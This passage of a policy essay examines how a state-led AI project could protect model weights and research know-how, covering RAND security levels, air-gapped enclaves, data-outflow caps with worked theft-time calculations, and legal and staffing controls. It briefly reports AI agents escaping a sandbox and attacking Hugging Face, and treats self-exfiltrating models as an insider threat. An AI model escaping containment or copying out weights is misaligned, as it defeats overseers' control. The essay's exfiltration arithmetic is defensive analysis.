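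Deleting the model afterwards would not restore the earlier position. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and developers save more copies along the way. An insider, or an attacker who exploits physical signals from the hardware, might have extracted the weights before monitoring began. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that shut down its project and destroyed every copy could not prove this to a rival, so the rival would have a reason to continue its own project.

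## Protecting model weights from theft

If a rival copies the project's weights, the project loses its lead at once. Weight security means preventing anyone from copying a model's weights without permission. Most computer security is designed so that victims can recover when some attacks succeed. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers, and a hospital can restore its records from a backup. But a developer cannot recall stolen weights, so it has to stop every attempt. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

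A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them easier to protect because, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. It also helps that few people need the weights themselves. Customers who buy answers and engineers who use the model to write code need only its output.

### Attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-in. With the experts' help, it rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker.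 Each security level (SL) on the scale is the protection a developer needs against one of these classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and indiscriminate attacks by more capable groups |
| SL2 | Professionals who take opportunities as they find them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the states best at cyber attack |
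| SL5 | Those same states' top-priority operations |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that SL5 has to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and using access that their state has built up over decades. The standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes engineers from the AI companies.

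The levels are less distinct in practice than in the table. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites intelligence officials who said that states often train or support criminals and terrorists. A developer worried only about such groups may therefore need some SL4 and SL5 measures. RAND's experts also agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Ratings based on public cases probably understate the danger, and a developer without access to intelligence cannot be sure that it has reached SL5.

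RAND's recommendations become stricter with each level. At SL3 they include interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. At SL5, according to the summary in *America's Superintelligence Project*, they include storing the weights on a completely isolated network, disabling most communication in the hardware, inspecting devices routinely, and proving mathematically that key hardware designs do what they should (formal verification). RAND also found, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, that preventing theft by a motivated state may be impossible without government help. This is one of the stronger arguments for state involvement, but a government could help without running the project itself, for example by having an agency share intelligence with a private company or test its defences.

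RAND concentrated on weights partly because other secrets are harder to protect. A model's architecture, the design the weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some research methods.

### What developers and governments have done

In 2025 the leading developers' public security commitments were far below SL5. Nevo, who led the RAND study, reviewed them that August in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo concluded that no existing facility or plan would allow full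 use of frontier models while defending them against a capable state's top-priority operations. The companies may have tightened their security since then, and their published commitments are only a rough guide to what they do in practice.

Some evidence suggests that developers have not always protected weights well. A speaker from the SL5 Task Force said in a 2025 talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly; the models came from Meta and Mistral. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports insiders' claims that states were regularly stealing the leading models' weights. Because the insiders are anonymous, their claims give a government reason to investigate but don't show how often theft occurs.

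Nevo attributes the weak commitments to the companies' incentives. A developer bears only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not. Both problems would exist under a contractor model unless the government paid for the security or required it of every contractor.

The US government had not made up for this by the summer of 2026. It had not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency was responsible for analysing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CAISI published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), as groundwork for future guidelines. It covers only the computing environment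 and leaves the site, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to other work. The draft is voluntary for private companies, although the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that regulators have often included NIST's security publications in what they expect.

The SL5 Task Force has the most ambitious timetable. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic contributed to its work, but this doesn't commit their companies to the standard. A state-led project that began in early 2027 would have to train its first models before SL5 was available, even if the task force meets its timetable.

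### Isolating the weights

A developer can reduce the risk of theft by keeping fewer copies of the model. Training creates many copies because engineers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots of the partly trained model that let them resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out, and existing standards do not adequately cover who may access it. The project could delete old checkpoints and guard the rest as strictly as the finished model, but deletion would leave fewer earlier versions to return to if engineers found a fault in training.

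Thiergart and colleagues would put every system that reads the most sensitive weights inside a "weight enclave", within a larger network that is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in the enclave, and nobody may write and try out programs there. Researchers can experiment in the larger network, where they run unreviewed code on confined machines with no direct access to the weights. The rooms have no wireless devices, and shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off, which an eavesdropper could otherwise use to learn what the machines are doing.

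An air gap makes theft harder but does not rule it out. Staff have to bring in software and training data, and either may contain hidden instructions meant to corrupt the model or the systems around it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all this material in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, with people reviewing anything flagged. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks when a sophisticated opponent designs them.

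Isolation also restricts how the project can train models. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly, so large transfers between them go on encrypted drives. Training across several sites normally requires the sites to exchange large updates over a network, so it may be impossible under these rules. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of drives a day, but they call this speculative. If no single site had enough electricity for the planned training run, the project would have to choose between a smaller model and weaker isolation.

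### Protecting the weights while the chips use them

Encryption easily protects weights in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, which leaves them exposed. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The AI chip proves cryptographically that it is genuine and is running approved software. It then receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them inside memory that the rest of the server cannot read, and encrypts any data it releases. An intruder who controlled the server's operating system would still not see the weights.

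Current chips only partly achieve this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly rely on the server's main processor for protection, and vendors do not claim that commercial designs withstand physical attacks. Existing products also cannot stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Chipmakers need years to add security features, so the project would have to give them its requirements long before it needed the chips.

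Two-person authorisation guards against insiders who have a legitimate reason to be near the weights. The system can split a cryptographic key so that two authorised people must act together to move or change a protected model. The National Security Agency began to require two people's approval for high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The rule stops one bribed or disgruntled employee but not two who conspire, so the project would also need to vet and monitor its staff. It would also need to treat the models themselves as possible insider threats. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026, as War on the Rocks reported, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct insider threat.

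Suppliers could undermine all these measures by delivering equipment with a hidden way in. *America's Superintelligence Project* gives the example of baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature, power and memory and keep working when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of them, so an intelligence service that corrupted its products could gain privileged access to many data centres. The project could restrict its purchases to approved manufacturers, and it could X-ray samples and test their electrical behaviour. A former intelligence official told the Harrises that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from mining to installation. The United States could not do this within a few years, because it depends on Taiwan for advanced AI chips and on China for much of its electrical equipment. The project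 would therefore have to assume that some components were compromised and ensure that no single one could send the weights out.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Thiergart and colleagues propose hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The cap limits theft even if nobody notices the intruder. It works only if the weights are much larger than the text and other results that need to leave for legitimate reasons.

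The following example uses illustrative figures. Suppose that the weights occupy 1 terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. A public service sends its customers 4 megabytes of text a second, which is roughly 700,000 English words. An internal project sends its researchers 40 kilobytes a second, or some 7,000 words. Each has an outbound channel just large enough for this traffic. If S is the size of the weights and B is the number of bytes that can leave each second, the time needed to copy them is:

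T = S / B

For the public service, 10^12 divided by 4 × 10^6 gives 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. For the internal project, 10^12 divided by 4 × 10^4 gives 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, by which time a rival might have trained an equivalent model itself. AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber attack. A project whose lead was no longer than that would lose little more from such a slow theft.

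These times assume that the thief uses the whole channel, leaving no room for legitimate answers to users. A more careful thief would hide the weights among those answers and use perhaps a tenth of the channel. He could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the model somewhat worse. The table shows the effect of halving the file this way.

| What the thief does | Public service (4 megabytes a second) | Internal project (40 kilobytes a second) |
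|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole channel | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| Uses the whole channel and halves the file | 1.4 days | 145 days |
| Uses a tenth of the channel | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| Uses a tenth of the channel and halves the file | 14 days | 4.0 years |

A planner can also choose the delay first and calculate the cap from it. For the theft to take at least a year, even if the thief halves the file's size and uses the whole channel, the cap has to be about 16 kilobytes a second. That is about 2,600 words a second, which is enough for several hundred people reading without a break but may be far too little for thousands of AI agents that write code and exchange results. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping such work inside the enclave and sending out only the conclusions, without the model's intermediate reasoning.

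A large public service is more exposed than the table suggests because it runs in many places. A thief who got into ten data centres with channels of this size and took a different tenth of the file from each would need only seven hours. The service also has to accept questions from strangers, any of whom may be probing for a weakness. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. In this example, serving the public would make copying a hundred times faster and require the project to give up the air gap. The project could avoid much of this added risk by offering the public an older model and keeping the newest one for internal use.

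The calculation fails if the weights leave by another route. The cap does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, and the encrypted drives that move between enclaves are an obvious target. The thief would also need the key, but a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long and would pass through even the internal channel in less than a thousandth of a second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the chips to hold their keys in hardware that the rest of the server cannot read.

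Radio signals and variations in power use could also reveal a key. Many specialists think these leak too little data for anyone to reconstruct the weights themselves. *America's Superintelligence Project* disputes this and calls direct extraction plausible for some states, but its reasons are redacted. The one demonstration it describes used the hardware's power consumption to recover the architecture of a small model, which is far less information than the weights of a large one.

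A thief may not need the whole file. One who already has an earlier version of the model might take only the differences, if they compress well. An incomplete set of weights would not normally work, but it could save a capable developer some of the training. A model's answers can also reveal something about its weights. AI Frontiers reports that researchers extracted whole sections of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. A cap on outbound data is therefore best suited to a project with few users, which can also monitor their queries.

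RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that run finished models at SL5 and do no training. They would strictly separate the parts of the system and connect them through data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND says these centres could be built now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most other work. A state-led project could use them to protect a model in service but would still need a secure place to train new models.

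### Whether a state would guard the weights better

Supporters of a state-led project usually assume that it would be more secure than private companies. Having fewer sites would help. If ten sites each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be about 40 per cent. A single site would therefore be safer unless its own risk were about eight times that of each of the ten. Real sites share software, suppliers and administrators, so their risks are less independent and closing some of them would help less.

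The state also has resources that a company cannot buy. Government projects can use encryption equipment that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than commercial equipment, and they can draw on official security clearances. Intelligence agencies can warn the defenders about a planned operation. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA test the most important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using previously unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception of staff. The defenders would then have to repair the critical weaknesses quickly. A commercial testing firm could not imitate a hostile intelligence service nearly as well as these agencies could.

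But a government project would also attract more determined attackers. A rival may now have to divide its effort among several American companies, and it cannot know which will build the best model. If there were a national project, the rival would know where to focus. AI Frontiers argues that rivals would consider almost any effort to infiltrate such a project justified. Locating it at one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories could make it an even more valuable target, since these laboratories remain central to the American nuclear deterrent, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes.

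The government's own record of protecting secrets is mixed. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It cites reports of secrets leaked from the NSA and of a collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained. These agencies had the clearances, guarded buildings and counterintelligence that a state-led project would rely on. Their failures show that government ownership does not replace technical limits that work even when an insider betrays the project or an intruder gets in. They are not evidence that AI companies are safer, since the companies have faced similar adversaries with fewer defences.

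Haste could cancel the state's advantages. An analysis by Lava Labs, reported by Townsend in SecurityWeek, concludes that developers cannot use their existing data centres as the blueprint for AI facilities. A government racing a rival would be tempted to use existing buildings and chips anyway. In its first year or two, such a project might have much the same equipment and staff as the companies it replaced, and far more spies trying to get in. It would probably become more secure than a private developer only once it had moved into purpose-built facilities.

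### The cost and the delay

Estimates of the cost are rough. Nevo says full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories. Even the low end of that range is well above the $5 billion the federal government had committed to the Genesis Mission. The money would have to be added to the project's research spending, and it would protect only the sites it paid for.

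*America's Superintelligence Project* reports one security expert's estimate that SL4 alone would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment" from the main companies. The same expert thought that SL5 would almost certainly need entirely new data centres, and several other specialists agreed. Building them can take well over a year. A former Israeli intelligence operative said that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard SL5 would be. These estimates date from April 2025 and come from interviews, and no published design or budget supports them.

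In the AI Frontiers article, Tschirhart and Stockton expect the project to need purpose-built data centres more secure than most of the sealed facilities where the government now handles classified material. They do not estimate the price or the total delay. The only delay they quantify is in hiring, because a standard government background check can take months or years. Nevo told them that only the small groups working directly with the most sensitive components would have to accept SL5 restrictions, because most laboratory work does not require read access to the full weights. If he is right, the project could begin most of its research before all the buildings and background checks were finished.

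The project could not safely postpone the rest of its security work. If it waited two years for secure facilities before training a frontier model, the delay would be longer than many estimates of its lead. If it trained in ordinary data centres, a rival might copy the weights before the secure site opened. Nevo suggests first building small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them, and moving a model there in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training. This would protect the model from later theft, but would do nothing about a copy already stolen from the training site.

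## Keeping research know-how and experts inside the project

A guarded data centre can keep model weights inside the project, but the researchers who know how to train the next model take that knowledge with them when they leave work each day. Some of it is already published in papers, textbooks and open-source code that any competent team can use, and a government can no longer withdraw it. The project would try to keep the rest, which consists of algorithmic secrets and the researchers' tacit knowledge.

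An engineer who resigns without taking any files may remember only which approaches failed. That knowledge consists mainly of algorithmic secrets, even though it exists only in her head, because she could write most of it on a single page. The tacit part is her sense of why the approaches failed and how to spot the next failure early. Tacit knowledge can also become explicit, as Shariati (2008) points out in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*. People who assemble uranium centrifuges need to wear fabric gloves, a detail that newcomers had to learn on the job until an article mentioned it.

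Knowing which approaches failed can be very valuable to a rival. Suppose a rival is considering ten approaches, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test on a large cluster. Testing them in random order would take 5.5 months on average. If the rival hires an engineer from the project who can rule out six that failed, the average falls to 2.5 months, even if she doesn't reveal which one works. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so her knowledge is most valuable for ideas that can only be ruled out through large, expensive experiments.

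A short idea is also much harder to guard than a large file. The cap of 40 kilobytes a second would delay the theft of the weights by months, but a 2,000-byte note describing a training method would get through in a twentieth of a second. A thief could also memorize the note and avoid the network entirely. A rival who uses the method can then claim to have discovered it, and the project may be unable to prove otherwise. Barnett and Scher think developers probably neglect the security of algorithmic secrets more than that of weights.

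### What the law can keep secret

American law offers several instruments, most of which Congress or the courts designed for other purposes.

| Instrument | What it covers | Would it cover the engineer's memory of failed approaches? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that the government owns, commissions or controls | Yes, if officials had classified the work |
| "Restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons, the material for them, and its use to produce energy | No |
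| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Only if someone had tried to patent them |
| Deemed-export rules | Release of controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals in the United States | Only if the rules listed the technology and she told a foreign national |
| Trade-secret law | Valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret | Often, but the owner would struggle to prove a breach |
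| Employment terms | People who have signed them | Yes, though California will not enforce most bans on joining a competitor |

Classification is the strongest of these for work inside the project. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, if they can describe the damage disclosure could do. Under a contractor model, this would cover research the government paid for. It would probably not cover a method the company had developed earlier with its own money, unless the contract gave the government control of it. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition, which could become an issue if the project had private competitors.

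Universities have more protection. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 189* (1985) defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and distinguishes it from proprietary research. Under Defense Department guidance reported by the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that studies government secrecy, classification is the only appropriate way to control fundamental research for national security reasons. A professor who discovered one of the project's methods independently, without government money, could normally publish it. A company's unpublished research is proprietary, so this policy does not protect it.

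The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 reaches further into private work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government can block a patent application and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention, even if the government neither owns nor controls the invention. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 356 new secrecy orders in fiscal year 2024, up from 125 the year before, and 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. But AI developers can avoid the Act entirely by not applying for patents, and a developer that wants to keep a training method secret would have little reason to apply.

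Under the deemed-export rules, a conversation in a California office can count as an export if one of the people present is a foreign national. The rules don't restrict what Americans tell each other, and they exempt permanent residents, people with asylum, published information and fundamental research.

Trade-secret law depends on what an employer can prove. Federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024 after finding that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. An engineer who takes no files leaves no such record. American law can treat her knowledge of failed experiments as a trade secret, but she can use it simply by not objecting when a colleague suggests something promising. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the law also leaves employees free to use their general knowledge, skill and experience. Courts would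 find it hard to separate these from what she learned about particular methods.

The government has the most power over people who have promised to keep its secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review before publication. The Court awarded the government his profits from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim the book contained classified information. A state-led project could require a similar agreement from everyone it hired.

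### Restraining people outside the project

Stopping outsiders from publishing is much harder. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. The best-known exception is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified material and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government argued that it could restrain even public information if someone combined it in a way that would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

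Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, since that would take a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". The departing engineer offers her new employer the same help. Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print in 1971. The "most vital difference", he wrote, was that Congress had passed a specific statute. The Atomic Energy Act defines restricted data by subject, so information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working at home.

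Even with this statute, the government kept the article out of print for only about eight months. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on open shelves at Los Alamos, and the government then reclassified them and closed the library, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. Officials also classified a letter in which physicists had told a senator where to find the alleged secret in public sources, but seven newspapers printed the letter. The government gave up after others had published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ruled on the injunction, so it does not bind other judges.

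AI research has no equivalent of the restricted-data law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find no existing authority to classify sensitive AI research and expect the courts to require a new act of Congress. Congress would have to decide which research the act covers. A definition that included every method of making training cheaper would also include much of ordinary computer science, while a list of known methods would leave out new ones.

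A statute would not settle the constitutional question either. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. To block a publication, the government would have to show that it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI comparable to that of a nuclear weapon. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would give government lawyers a real incident to cite, but a break-in at one company is far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. The government would also struggle to show that one paper on training efficiency would lead directly to a catastrophe.

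Rulemaking would also take time. An agency usually needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it can ask ten or more companies or people the same questions, and Mark and Scher estimate that getting clearance can take more than 200 days. That is about as long as closed models' lead over open ones in AISI's cyber tests. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from the slowest procedures.

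### Controls on staff

How many people the project would have to control depends on which groups it includes. Scher gives a range from thousands, for the technical staff of the frontier companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the people relevant to frontier development. Many of those who did not work for the project would still know some of what it wanted to protect.

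Controls on staff usually start with a security clearance, which involves investigating a person's finances, contacts and past. The law on access to classified information in the U.S. Congress's *2012 US Code* (2012) also provides for employees to report relevant foreign travel. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. He also suggests rooms without personal devices, and software that records what researchers do on their work computers. These measures would make it harder to copy documents and might reveal suspicious contacts, but researchers would still remember what they had learned.

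Dividing the project into compartments limits how much each person knows. The team that prepares the data does not need to know how the training code works, and neither that team nor the one that writes the code needs the results of every large experiment. A spy who recruits one member therefore gets only what that member knows. Publication review, in which officials check papers and talks before release, guards against careless disclosure. It has less effect on deliberate disclosure, because people who leak secrets on purpose can bypass the review.

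Controls on where researchers work after they leave are the weakest part of the system in the United States. Many of the leading AI companies are in California, which voids most agreements not to join a competitor. Britain allows such agreements within limits, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff for up to a year. An American project could instead pay departing researchers to stay out of the field for 12 months, by which time much of what they knew might be out of date. If the project employed 5,000 researchers and a tenth of them left each year, paying each leaver $1 million would cost $500 million a year. Each researcher would have to agree to the arrangement, and those most eager to leave might refuse.

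As a precedent for paying people not to spread what they know, Barnett and Scher point to the incentives that kept former Soviet scientists away from nuclear weapons work in the 1990s. The project would have to offer AI researchers far more, because rich employers compete for them, while the Soviet scientists had often lost their salaries.

### Foreign researchers and movement between countries

Clearances are a particular problem for AI because so many of its researchers come from abroad. As a rule, only American citizens can hold one, although agencies can grant foreign nationals limited access. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that 47 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. At American institutions, MacroPolo put that share at 38 per cent, slightly above the 37 per cent who had taken theirs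 in the United States. These figures only roughly describe frontier developers, because MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at a leading conference, from universities as well as companies. The New York Times reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were immigrants, seven of them born in China.

These figures do not measure how many people the project would have to exclude, because many immigrants have become citizens and can apply for a clearance, and being born abroad is not evidence of disloyalty. Most also seem to stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 still did. A project that turned such people away would lose their work, and some might take what they knew to a rival.

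The United States has already made the mistake of driving away an expert who then helped a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 when officials accused him of communist sympathies. The government held him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him go to China, where he went on to lead the missile programme.

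China has taken a more direct approach to keeping its experts. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials select people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. By September they had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate exit-ban rules, in force since 15 September, cover possible threats to industrial and technological security. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and the ministry concerned did not comment.

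Requiring exit permits keeps researchers in the country, where officials can watch them. It also gives younger engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to need a permit, a risk that both reports mention. An analyst quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers to keep some ability to move, while students and mid-career engineers travel less. He says "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning know-how that isn't written down. The country that imposes the limits also loses, because its own engineers learn less from foreigners.

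In late 2026, the United States had no publicly known exit permits for private AI staff, though a June 2026 order on access to models also covered foreign employees. Its other recent restrictions mostly applied to people entering the country. In September 2025, for example, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. This payment does not keep know-how in the country, and it may encourage researchers to work for competitors elsewhere.

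### What the atomic bomb suggests

The Manhattan Project had guarded sites, vetting and wartime censorship, but Soviet intelligence still got the design of the plutonium bomb. Its main source at Los Alamos was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information too. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American design.

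The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The estimate is plausible because Soviet designers had a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own ready to test in 1951. The spies could not supply uranium or a working reactor, and getting these took much of the four years between the theft and the first Soviet test. A rival that stole AI methods would similarly still need chips. But a rival that already had a large cluster could use a stolen method within weeks.

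MacKenzie and Spinardi were more hopeful in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Drawing on interviews with American weapons designers and the history of other countries' programmes, they argued that bomb design depends on judgement that people acquire over years of work with experienced colleagues and can't get from documents alone. If so, a country that obtains the secrets still has to develop much of the skill itself, and a country that stopped designing bombs could eventually lose the ability.

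Britain's experience is the closest historical match to the engineer with no files. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the exchange of information, so they had to reconstruct much of the work from memory and limited records. Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952, taking longer than the Manhattan Project even though it employed veterans of that project. This only partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. Britain was also short of money and had to build its own reactors, so the length of its programme does not show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

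Tacit knowledge probably slows the spread of AI less than it slows the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb designer could test a complete weapon only rarely, whereas an AI researcher can run many small experiments in a week and learn from each. Much of the procedure is also in the code, which a computer can run without the author's skill. And AI can supply some of the missing experience. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) suggests that it may lower the tacit barriers even in nuclear design and fabrication. Large training runs are an exception because they are expensive and rare, so a newcomer cannot easily get the experience of people who have rescued one from failure.

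### Whether the knowledge would stay inside

The argument for containing know-how holds only if the decisive knowledge is secret, few people hold it, the project can keep those people, and others will not rediscover what they know.

The decisive knowledge is probably not secret, since open-weight developers have stayed within months of leading companies that published little. Some secrets may still matter a great deal, particularly the results of experiments that only the largest clusters can run. Scher thinks that if frontier groups stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders would have to rely on the open-source community, which he estimates is perhaps several months behind. He adds that this would delay a restricted research project at first but give no lasting assurance that the project had not advanced.

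The knowledge would be confined to a few people only if the project were small and new. Suppose each holder has a one in 1,000 chance of passing on the important secrets in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 holders, the chance of at least one leak is 26 per cent a year. With 5,000, it is more than 99 per cent. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred would therefore be much safer than a merger of whole companies. But the thousands of people left out would still know the methods in use when the project began, so the project could hope to protect only what it discovered afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges the same difficulty for a ban on research, because know-how has already spread through the private sector.

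The United States can punish researchers for disclosing secrets but cannot make them keep working. Good pay, interesting problems and access to the largest clusters would keep many of them, perhaps better than legal threats. Secrecy would drive some away because they could no longer publish, travel freely or discuss their work. American courts could not reach those who left for a country that refused to cooperate. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit many top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing, because there are so few of them. That would help the United States detect a rival's project, but it would also help rivals detect an American one.

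The strongest objection to keeping know-how inside the project is that rivals could rediscover it. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A rival also does not need people trained in America. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution, found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

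Rediscovery can still fail or take time. In *Progressive*, Judge Warren described how French physicists in the late 1930s left an important step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year. Mark and Scher quote an official history that describes how, in 1940, scientists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding that one result may have sent the German programme in the wrong direction for the rest of the war. But this depended on a German mistake, and a project cannot plan on its rivals making one. AI also has many more researchers working on each problem than nuclear physics had then.

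AI that can do research would weaken all four premises if outsiders had it. Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but would need only compute if models were capable enough. If a rival stole such a model, clearances and travel rules would no longer matter much. Inside the project, the same models could improve secrecy by doing work that would otherwise require hundreds of people to know the methods. The project could also record everything the models did, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human staff that closely. Which effect was larger would depend on how secure the weights were and whether rivals soon had comparable models of their own.

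On this evidence, controlling know-how would probably delay a capable state by months, or by a year or two if it also lacked the chips for large experiments. The project should therefore concentrate on protecting the results of its largest runs. Ideas that a small team could find with eight chips are hardly worth guarding. Secrecy about training methods adds little protection against terrorists and most criminals, because they could not afford to use the methods.

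### What compartments would cost safety research

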